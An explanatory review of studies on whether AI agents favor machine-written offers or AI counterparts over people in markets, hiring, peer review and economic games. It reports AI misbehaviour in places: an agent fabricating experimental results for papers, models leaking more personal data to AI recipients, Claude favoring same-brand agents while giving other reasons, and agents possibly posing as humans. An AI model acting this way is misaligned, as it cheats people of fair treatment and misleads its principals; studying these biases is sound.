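# How people fare when AI agents favor other AI agents in markets, negotiations and shared commons

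## What does it mean for an AI agent to favor other AI, and who could lose?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for someone, such as searching for a product, answering a customer, haggling over a price or sorting job applications. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, calls whoever deploys such an agent its principal. A principal may be a shopper who sends an agent to buy something or a company that puts one in charge of its sales.

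AI agents now deal with people and with each other in the same markets. AI favoring means treating a machine-written offer, or a machine on the other side of a deal, better than an equally good human one. If agents do this often, people could lose sales, jobs and shares of common resources that they would have won on merit. But a person can also lose to a machine because it bargains better or answers sooner, and much of the difficulty in studying AI favoring is distinguishing these losses from the ones that favoring causes.

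Shopping agents are common enough that retailers have to decide whether to admit them. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) that Amazon blocks outside agents, while other retailers set different limits. On the selling side, ordinary merchants can now get an agent like Walmart's, according to its *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026).

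### One buyer, two offers

Suppose a café owner asks a purchasing agent to buy a teapot. The agent receives two offers for the same model, one written by a shopkeeper and the other by a seller's agent on behalf of a larger shop. The café owner is the purchasing agent's principal, and the larger shop is the principal of the seller's agent. The shopkeeper and the seller's agent are both counterparts of the purchasing agent. A counterpart is whoever is on the other side of a deal, a game or a selection decision, human or not.

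A market like this can include unassisted people, AI-assisted people and autonomous agents. The shopkeeper is unassisted, writing and bargaining without AI help and keeping whatever the sale brings in. If the shopkeeper had asked a chatbot to draft the offer, then checked and sent it, the shopkeeper would be AI-assisted, meaning someone who takes advice or drafts from AI but makes the decisions. The seller's agent is autonomous. It writes and sends offers and may close the deal without anyone approving each step, and the profit goes to the shop that deployed it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same groups: ordinary humans, humans with help from a language model, and agents built on one.

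An AI-assisted person still makes the decisions, while an agent makes them on the person's behalf. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people access to the same language model in three roles while they traded colored chips in groups of three. As an advisor, the model proposed a trade, which the player could accept or reject. As a coach, it commented on a trade the player had drafted. As a delegate, it traded by itself. Players with an advisor or a coach are AI-assisted people, while players who hand their turn to the delegate have an agent in their place. The distinction affected results because players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored the model's suggestions and drifted back toward the trades people make unaided.

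### Four reasons why a person might do worse

Say the shopkeeper loses the sale, or makes it at a lower price than the seller's agent would have got.

Skill may explain it, since the shopkeeper may write a dull description, forget to mention free delivery or give way too early on price. AI models also differ in skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market the AI company ran among its own staff, the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when a stronger model represented the seller.

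A shopkeeper with an excellent offer can still lose the sale to an AI agent that is faster or easier to reach. An agent replies within seconds at any hour, and it may receive inquiries through a software channel that no person watches. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents bought restaurant meals and contractors' services from businesses' agents. Depending on the model and the market, the first proposal to arrive won 60 to 100 percent of the time. Even the most balanced buyer, GPT-4.1 in the market for contractors, took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Every seller was an AI agent, so a preference for AI over people can't explain the pattern. A shopkeeper who replies hours later would still lose nearly every such sale.

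A purchasing agent may also rate an offer more highly because it reads like machine prose, even if the goods and terms are no better and the agent has no information about who wrote the offer. Laurito and colleagues found that language models chose items with descriptions written by language models more often than human judges did, and they called this preference AI–AI bias. Self-preference is a narrower term for a model's extra preference for text from that same model. "Preference" here means a pattern in choices and implies nothing about feelings.

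Finally, the purchasing agent may treat a counterpart better because it believes the counterpart is a machine, regardless of how the offer is worded. A label on the offer is enough to create that belief. What agents believe about a counterpart can change their choices. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents dividing points favored their own group over another group of agents, but stopped when the experimenters described the other group as human.

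Only a preference for machine-like text and a preference for counterparts believed to be machines count as AI favoring. Differences in skill, speed and access make up the capability gap, which can appear even if the purchasing agent ignores whether a seller is a machine. The purchasing agent may still be at fault. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer shops poorly, and its principal should want it to wait, but it isn't favoring AI, because it treats slow machines as badly as slow people.

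The two kinds of favoring also harm different people. If the agent responds to wording, the shopkeeper can avoid the disadvantage by having a chatbot write the offer, but that doesn't remove a disadvantage based on identity if the offer still carries a human name.

### Splitting a $4 gap

Suppose the operator of an online market reviews many sales of the same teapot to purchasing agents. Sellers' agents got $20 on average, and unassisted shopkeepers got $16. The figures are invented, but the procedure for dividing up the $4 difference would work on real ones.

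The operator first has an AI assistant rewrite the messages in the shopkeepers' offers and changes nothing else. The offers arrive as late as before and still carry a label identifying the seller as a person. The average price rises to $17.50.

That $1.50 has two causes, because the assistant makes the offers better and also makes them sound machine-written. Laurito and colleagues handled the same problem by showing both versions of a text to people who did not know which was which. If human buyers in a similar test would pay $1 more for the assistant's version, the operator can attribute $1 to better offers and the remaining $0.50 to the purchasing agents' preference for machine-like text. This split is only an estimate. People may also be swayed by polished machine prose, which would make the $1 too high, or they may overlook real improvements that the agents noticed, which would make it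 too low.

Next, the operator equalizes response time by holding all offers for an hour and releasing them together. The price rises to $19, so speed and access account for $1.50. Last, the operator removes the labels and anything else that reveals who is a person. The price rises to $20, so the preference for counterparts believed to be machines accounts for the final $1.

| Change to the shopkeepers' offers | Average price | Gain | Cause |
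|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16.00 | | |
| An assistant rewrites the messages | $17.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 skill, $0.50 preference for machine-like text |
| All offers arrive together | $19.00 | $1.50 | Speed and access |
| Labels come off | $20.00 | $1.00 | Preference for counterparts believed to be machines |

With these numbers, AI favoring costs the shopkeepers $1.50 per teapot and the capability gap costs them $2.50. A free writing assistant and a waiting period would recover all but $1 of that $4 loss.

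The order in which the operator makes the three changes can affect how much each one appears to help. If purchasing agents take the first acceptable offer, as they mostly did in the market that Bansal and colleagues built, better wording on a late offer earns the seller nothing. An assistant added before the waiting period would therefore seem useless, and the waiting period would get the credit for both. To avoid this, the operator can test the changes in all six possible orders and average the gain from each. The assistant's text also has to reach the buyer intact, and the chip traders' habits suggest it often won't if shopkeepers can edit it.

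Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, carried out something close to the last step with real money, though their buyers were people. Participants designed small computer games with an AI coding agent, an AI designed other games on its own, and buyers stated what they would pay to play each one. When buyers were not told who had designed a game, they could not tell, and they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the participants' games. When they were told, the premium was 6.0 cents, and the difference is well within chance. The AI's lead in that market looks like a capability gap with no detectable identity effect.

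Taking the labels off could even lower the shopkeepers' price, if the buyers would rather deal with people.

### The basic games

Real sales involve reputation, delivery, taste and luck, so researchers often study how agents and people treat each other in small games, where the rules set the payoff of every choice.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to give to another player, who can neither refuse nor reply. The recipient's skill and speed therefore don't affect the split. If an agent gives $5 to recipients it believes to be machines and $4 to recipients it believes to be people, the recipient's perceived identity is the obvious explanation for the difference.

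The prisoner's dilemma adds a second decision-maker. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For example, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Results from this game are harder to interpret because an agent that cooperates more with machines may be favoring them, or it may expect them to return the cooperation over many rounds.

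A public goods game extends the same conflict to a shared pot, and it is the usual stand-in for a commons such as a fishery. In the version that Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave to pairs of language models, each player receives 10 points per round and chooses how many to contribute. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. A player who contributes C points out of a total of T therefore ends the round with

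(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2.

Two players start with 10 points each. If one puts 8 points into a shared pot and the other puts in 2, the pot grows from 10 to 16 and each gets 8 back, so the generous player finishes with 10 points and the other with 16. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so the selfish choice is to keep everything, but both players finish with 16 if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing. Long and Teplica found that models changed their contributions when the instructions described the opponent as a copy of the same model instead of "another AI agent".

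Bargaining over a surplus is the game closest to the teapot sale. Surplus is what a party gains from a deal compared with making no deal. If the shopkeeper would accept anything above $12 and the café owner would pay up to $24, they have $12 to divide. At a price of $20, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $4. At $16, the seller gains $4 and the buyer gains $8. Surplus is a better measure of harm than price because a price only a fifth lower cuts the seller's gain in half.

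With three players, someone can also be left out. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, and any two players could settle without the third. The screen labeled each opponent Human or AI, but all the players were people under the same rules, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label. In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned about 18 percent less per round. They were somewhat less likely to be part of a deal, but most of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the deals they did join.

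### Who bears the loss

Unassisted people, including small sellers and the job applicants and authors whose work a model screens, are exposed to all four causes at once. AI-assisted people can avoid part of the problem by paying for access to a leading model, so that they aren't marked down for their own prose. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a gate tax. People who can't afford it lose opportunities, and those who pay it spend money without improving their goods.

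The buyer loses too. In the invented market, the café owner pays a seller's agent $1.50 more for the same teapot because of machine prose and a machine label. That money goes to the shop behind the agent, so a contest that looks like people against machines is also one between groups of people. People who use agents won't always have an advantage, either. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans, and the penalty was about as large as for AI players acting on their own.

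Laurito and colleagues describe a more speculative future in which only autonomous agents and companies that keep their models closed can use the best models. Agents that prefer machine-written offers might then trade more and more with each other. The shopkeeper could no longer catch up by buying a better assistant, because none would be for sale.

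## Do AI systems choose machine-written offers over human-written ones?

In the invented teapot market, purchasing agents paid an extra $0.50 for offers just because they read like machine-written text. Researchers test real models for this effect by showing a model two texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asking it to pick one. They don't tell the model who wrote each text, so labels can't affect its choice, but differences in writing quality still can.

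### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each product already had the shop's description, each paper its abstract and each film a Wikipedia plot summary, all written by people. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 then wrote rival versions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

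The experimenters tried to keep the facts the same in both versions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's name. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract and had to write one of similar length, because its abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the human ones. The film summaries are less well controlled because the model got only a title and a year. It had to recall the plot, so its summary may have contained different facts from Wikipedia's.

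The same five models then had to recommend one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy from each pair, and they saw every pair twice, once in each order. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, later rebuilt the results from the study's public files. In the rebuilt results, the models chose the machine-written version about 78 percent of the time for products, 61 percent for papers and 63 percent for films, averaged over all 25 combinations of writer and chooser.

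The human judges were 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, who compared the unlabeled human texts with the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues counted as bias only the gap between the models' choices and the human judges' choices.

| Item | Writer | People choosing the machine text | Models choosing the machine text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
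| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Most people preferred the shop's own product description, while the models preferred the machine-written one. The gap between people and models was much smaller for papers and films. People also leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts and plot summaries, so part of the models' preference there may be a response to better writing.

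### Were the raters a fair measure of quality?

Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that human texts, especially by amateurs, may be less polished than a model's. Part of the apparent bias would then be a reaction to quality, and Yu suggested repeating the test with expert writers. Yu also doubted that the experiment showed discrimination by identity, because the texts were unlabeled and the models may have responded to surface features of style without recognizing who or what wrote them.

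In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts had already written most of the texts, since sellers often hire professionals to describe products and researchers take great care over abstracts. They added that if the models had only been rewarding effective writing, the human raters should have chosen the same texts just as often. They were willing to describe the effect as a reaction to style, but pointed out that this leaves the people who lose out no better off. Under either description, a chooser is making a mistake if it treats a style of prose as evidence of a better product.

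The reply deals well with the worry about amateurs, at least for products and abstracts, but is weaker on the raters. Six people per kind of item can't represent shoppers in general, and they weren't spending their own money. They could also say they had no preference, while the models had to pick, so the human and model percentages aren't strictly comparable. As in the teapot example, people's taste is also only a rough guide to quality. Kulveit and colleagues agreed that the test needs larger and more varied panels. A different panel would be unlikely to eliminate the 53-point gap on products, but it might well eliminate the gaps of 11 to 17 points on papers and films.

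### How position distorts single results

Language models often pick an option because of its position in the prompt. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the first of two films 73 percent of the time, and Llama did the same with products. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either the human-written or the machine-written offers, but it also moves the result toward 50 percent.

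Suppose a chooser takes the first text 80 percent of the time without regard to content. In the other 20 percent of cases it responds to content, and then it picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. The machine text comes first in half of all trials, so its overall share is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

A 90 percent preference has shrunk to what looks like a mild 58 percent.

The distortion also varies between pairings. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin found a record of which position the model chose, it chose the first option between 11 and 92 percent of the time. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, position alone decided 72 percent of the items, compared with 26 percent when it judged other models' descriptions. As a result, it chose its own text over the human one only 63 percent of the time. Among items where it made the same choice in both orders, the figure was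 83 percent. Llama favored its own writing and other models' writing about equally, but the 63 percent figure understates its preference for its own.

A single pairing of writer and chooser is therefore weak evidence, but the general preference for machine-written text holds across models that favor opposite positions in a list. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of models that judge summaries, larger models tended to favor the last summary shown and smaller ones the first, but both preferred machine-written summaries to human ones.

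### Their own prose, or any machine's?

If each model favored its own writing, sellers would have to find out which model a buyer uses and write their offers with it, whereas one good assistant would work for every buyer if all models favored the same prose. Laurito and colleagues used the same five models to write offers and to choose between them, so their data can help settle which is true, and Żatuchin reanalyzed all 21,828 valid trials to test this.

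For each kind of item, the results form a grid of five writers by five choosers. Some writers' texts do well with every chooser, and some choosers take machine text more often whoever wrote it. Żatuchin's model allows for both:

share choosing the machine text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (if writer and chooser are the same model) + noise.

The last effect, γ, is the own-model premium. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the five same-model results minus the average of the other twenty. For products, that is 78.8 − 77.5, or 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Pooling all three grids gives a premium of 1.9 points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6).

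Żatuchin tested whether chance could produce a premium this large by shuffling which chooser counted as the "same" model for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a pooled premium at least as large as the real one, so there is no good evidence of an own-model effect. The pooled premium would look highly significant if every trial were counted as an independent observation, but the results vary between pairings much more than they would if the trials were independent.

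The negative result is also informative because the test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a pooled premium of 5 points, though it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The models' shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions is far larger than that. Each of the five models chose them between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. Żatuchin has a business interest in the answer, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public and the rebuilt grids match every published value.

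### Résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) appears to contradict this. It reported that language models prefer résumés they wrote over those written by humans or other models.

The experiment used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had posted on a résumé-building site before language models came into wide use. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of limited length. The rest of the résumé stayed the same. Each model then acted as the employer's screener. It saw its own summary and the applicant's in random order and picked the stronger one.

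Xu and colleagues measure bias as the gap between two selection rates, so their figures can't be compared directly with shares. Their result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a bias of 82 percent, means that the model would pick its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent. On the same scale, the 89 percent share for GPT-4's product descriptions would be a bias of 78 percent.

Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, with raw gaps between 26 and 98 percent. Some of that preference could reflect better writing, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They used a regression to adjust for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still had gaps of 67 to 82 percent, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had a gap of 28 percent. These measures capture only part of what makes a summary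 good, so the researchers also had people judge some of the pairs without knowing the source. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, kept choosing their own summaries even where the people had preferred the applicant's. This control is more convincing but small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each model.

The preference also appeared in a more realistic test, where the models polished an applicant's existing summary instead of writing a new one, though it was weaker overall.

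The only machine-written text in these comparisons was the screener's own, so they can't distinguish a preference for its own prose from a preference for machine prose in general. Comparisons between models are more informative, and they don't show consistent self-preference. Before any adjustment for quality, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to GPT-4o's, DeepSeek-V3 about 64 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 70 percent. DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries therefore isn't by itself evidence of self-preference.

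After the regression adjustment, DeepSeek still favored its own text by 12 percent against GPT-4o's and 15.5 percent against Llama's. Llama showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o still favored DeepSeek's text. With human judgments as the standard of quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The only published interval, for Llama against GPT-4o, ran from −22 to 47 percent.

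The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, models strongly prefer machine-written text to human text, and any extra preference for their own text is small and inconsistent. DeepSeek, which was not among the five models Żatuchin analyzed, may be an exception. A job applicant could probably remove most of the disadvantage by using any capable assistant, without guessing which model the employer uses.

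### Shortlists, and two attempts at a remedy

To estimate how this preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, 30 times each. Each round had five candidates, and each candidate entered twice, once with a human-written résumé summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then picked four of the ten résumés for interview. Résumés with machine-written summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

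These figures probably overstate the effect on a real shortlist. Every human-written résumé in the simulation competed with a machine-written one for an identically qualified candidate, so the choice depended heavily on wording. Real applicants differ in experience and education, and those differences should often matter more than wording.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a résumé and judge only its content. The bias fell from 79 to 30 percent for Llama, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. Employers have little reason to leave out this free instruction, but they couldn't rely on it to remove the bias.

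The other remedy was a majority vote among the original screener and two very small versions of Llama that had shown little or no preference for their own text. This worked better, reducing the bias to between 23 and 30 percent for all three screeners. But even two extra voters choosing at random would have halved the bias, from 82 to 41 percent for GPT-4o, because the majority would agree with the original screener only three times out of four. Random votes would weaken the screener's ability to pick out the better résumé in the same way. Before adopting such a panel, an employer would want to know that the small models can tell good candidates from bad ones.

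### Newer models and real decisions

Few tests have used models from 2026 as choosers. The best available is *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of scientific peer review that has since been updated with newer models. It compares 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with papers an AI agent wrote on matching topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, reviewed all the papers and gave the machine-written ones significantly higher scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same preference, but human reviewers did not.

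This suggests that the bias isn't limited to older models, but the comparison is less controlled than the one with products. The two sets of papers described different research, and the agent made up its experimental results because running the experiments would have cost too much. Li and colleagues stopped it from claiming bigger improvements than the matched human papers did, but GPT-5.5 may still have scored some papers too highly because it failed to detect weak science. Wording probably played some part, because papers also tended to score higher after a language model had polished them.

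*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) has the opposite limitation, since it uses recent models as writers but only one model as a judge. It compares 100 short stories by people from an online forum with 100 by five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Human readers and one open-source model rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The human readers' ratings differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and favored the machine stories on both. The AI judge scored the machine stories higher on all 11. For novelty, people gave the human stories 3.03 out of 5 and the machine stories 3.18, a difference well within chance, while the judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. The two sets of stories were written from different prompts, but that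 can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger in the judge's scores than in people's.

The main contrary evidence comes from real decisions. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had involved a language model. At first, reviewers who used AI seemed to favor AI-assisted papers. At ICLR, they scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

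The extra generosity toward AI-assisted papers disappeared after accounting for paper quality. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient toward weak papers, whether or not AI had helped write them, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. In these reviews, though, a person was usually involved in setting the score. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write reviews on its own, its ratings were so similar that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. People who reviewed with AI help were much less lenient than the model.

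## Do AI agents treat a counterpart better when told it is an AI?

The models that preferred machine-written product descriptions were not told who wrote them. When models were told whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, they sometimes favored machines, but in several experiments they treated people better.

### Dividing points between groups

Wang and colleagues adapted a classic social psychology test in which people assigned to meaningless groups still favor their own. They split 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, where giving more to one recipient meant giving less to the other. The agents tended to favor recipients from their own group, whether the outsider's loss was small or large.

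When told that the other group was human, the agents chose options near the middle, much as they did when both recipients came from the same group. So only AI outsiders lost points, which is close to the opposite of favoring AI.

This protection lasts only while the agent is confident that it is dealing with a person. The bias could return when agents had doubts, and Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate these beliefs. Even without an attacker, a shopkeeper dealing with a purchasing agent through a web form may be unable to prove they are human. An experiment that tells agents the other side is human therefore shows how they treat people under favorable conditions.

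### Whose answers a model follows

Agents also have to decide whose information to rely on, for instance when other buyers' reviews contradict their own reading of a product. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable models questions with one correct answer, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to science and logic. Each question came with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers counted how often a model switched from the answer it had given alone to the group's.

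The description of the seven participants varied between trials. In some they were described as AI assistants or people, and in others as models from the same family or a different one. Another version assigned everyone to a meaningless blue or green group.

| Source of the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
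| People | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| Models from another family | 6.9% |
| The model's own color group | 16.4% |
| The other color group | 4.2% |

Models followed a wrong majority more often when its members were labeled as fellow AIs than when they were unlabeled. They heavily discounted most outsiders, even those who differed only in color, but didn't significantly discount people.

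Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people. They also point out that the models may have assumed the unlabeled participants were people. If so, the 13.3 percent baseline would already measure the effect of human majorities, and comparing it with 11.8 percent would be weak evidence about whether models discount people. In a direct comparison of the AI and human majorities, which avoids this problem, the AI majority was 5.6 points more persuasive.

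That effect is small by human standards. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues used as their template, people's agreement with an obviously wrong answer rose from 32 to 58 percent when the answer came from their own group.

Models were more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group when one outsider gave the correct answer. Averaged over the three ways of forming groups, they followed the majority 16.7 percent of the time when it was unanimous and 21.4 percent of the time when an outsider contradicted it. The increase was smallest when the outsider was a person among AIs, but someone who correctly contradicts several AI agents still can't count on persuading another one.

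All these models had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues had them reason step by step first, the models followed an unlabeled wrong majority only 6.7 percent of the time. They followed a wrong majority from their own group 8.1 percent of the time on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bias may therefore be weaker in agents that reason before they act, as many current ones do.

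### Trusting experts but betting on algorithms

A model's stated trust can be a poor predictor of its choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared the two in eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, tested in mid-2024. They first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as piloting a plane and recommending music. All eight models rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered its ratings further.

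Next, the researchers showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that always backed the better record would have chosen each half the time.

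The models favored the algorithm, betting on it 69.9 percent of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. The preference was weakest for diagnosing heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8 percent of the time, the cardiologist 34.6 percent, and otherwise had no preference. In all six tasks, five of the eight models were significantly more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the expert.

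These models are old, and the smaller ones were more likely to back the weaker algorithm. A label can more easily sway a model that can't tell which record is better, so stronger models may do better. An algorithm that predicts exam results is also quite different from an AI agent that sells goods. But the contrast between the models' ratings and their bets is a good reason to distrust any test of AI favoring that only asks a model whom it trusts.

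### Requests from AI agents

Models can also be more suspicious of machines than of people. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a license held by a competitor. Each request had two versions, one from a person and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent.

Models refused the AI agent more often than a person for every type of request. The odds of refusal were 2.01 times as high when the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, 2.24 times as high when the user wanted someone else to lose power, and 2.13 times as high when the user wanted to take power from someone. With odds 2.13 times as high, a model that refuses a person's request 20 percent of the time would refuse an AI agent's request about 35 percent of the time.

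Much of this seems to be a specific reluctance to help AI agents gain power or weaken others, which many people would consider sensible. For comparison, Martorell and colleagues included requests that models often refuse even though they shift no power, such as requests for dark fiction. On these, the odds of refusing an AI agent were still 1.43 times as high, so the models were also somewhat reluctant to help AI agents in general. More capable models were more biased against AI agents on the requests about power, but not detectably so on the others.

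The experiment covers only users asking for advice. A model that won't help an AI agent take a rival's license might still buy from that agent on normal terms. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results, because most identity effects in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues disappeared once models reasoned first.

Martorell and colleagues warn that this bias gives AI agents an incentive to pose as people. If many did, other agents would have reason to doubt anyone who claimed to be human. Real people could then lose the fair treatment that Wang and colleagues observed, because it depended on agents being sure their counterpart was human.

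Language models are not suspicious of machines in every kind of decision. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports that they leak more personal data when told that the recipient is an AI agent rather than a person. The paper defines the effect loosely, counting any model that leaks more to agents in even one context. When the effect occurs, the person harmed may be whoever the data describes, rather than the agent's principal or counterpart.

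### Labels on literary texts

In tests without labels, models often preferred machine-written text, but a truthful label can reverse that preference. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one minor incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels that presented GPT-4's text as the human one.

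| Judges | Chose GPT-4's text without labels | With correct labels | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models chose each writer about equally often. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The models' bias was about as large when the labels read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited one text to "an award-winning AI" and the other to "a human", so it wasn't just deference to a famous author. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

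If labels worked this way in markets, honestly labeling text as human-written or AI-written could offset some of the advantage that AI-written text has with AI buyers. But readers tend to value human authorship in literature for its own sake, and models may have learned this from them. Labeling a shopkeeper's description of a teapot as human-written might help it much less.

### Favoring by brand

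Some models treat other AI models differently depending on whether they belong to the same family. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how often five recent models comforted, helped or protected other AI models at work. Across seven settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 48 percent of the time when the recipient was also a Claude model and 36 percent when it came from another developer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also favored its own family, while xAI's Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse.

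In one setting, Claude could give up resources to another agent that needed them. The researchers varied the other agent's label independently of its actual model. Claude shared 51 percent of the time with a GPT model labeled as Claude, but only 15 percent of the time with a Claude model labeled as GPT. The label clearly affected how often Claude shared, but the actual model had no significant effect.

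Claude typically didn't mention the label in its explanations. It usually described sharing as efficient when the other agent appeared to be Claude, and usually said it had to focus on its own task when the other agent appeared to be a different model. Claude also rated the two models as about equally capable, so the difference doesn't seem to come from a belief that Claude would make better use of the resources.

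Every recipient in these experiments was an AI model, so the results can't show whether Claude would treat a person as well as another Claude, as badly as a GPT model, or better than either. Cassel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that included people, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, by Xie and colleagues (2024). It used trust games, in which one player sends money, the amount is multiplied, and the recipient decides how much to return. Most models sent less to AI recipients than to human ones, which is the opposite of favoring AI. This isn't clear evidence that the models cared more about people, because they may have expected machines to return less.

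If agents favor some brands of AI over others, they could still harm people who use agents. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. Two equally creditworthy people would get different loans because they chose different assistants.

An operator's instructions can affect how an agent treats its counterpart more than the label does. In a related setting, Claude nearly always shared when its instructions made it responsible for all the agents' results, and almost never when they made it responsible only for its own service. The other agent's identity made the most difference when the instructions barely described Claude's role. A company that deploys an agent with vague instructions may therefore make this kind of bias more likely.

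### When it helps to be recognized as human

None of these experiments measured what a purchasing agent pays for the same goods to a seller labeled as a person and to one labeled as a machine. In a real market, the $1 identity penalty in the teapot example could be zero, or people could receive a premium instead.

The results suggest that the effect depends on what the agent is deciding. Models leaned toward machines when they chose whose answer or prediction to rely on, and toward people when they judged literary style or decided how much money to send. People who sell forecasts, diagnoses or advice may therefore be more exposed to this bias toward AI than novelists are. The pattern is tentative, since it comes from a handful of tasks, and it could change with newer models or more time to reason.

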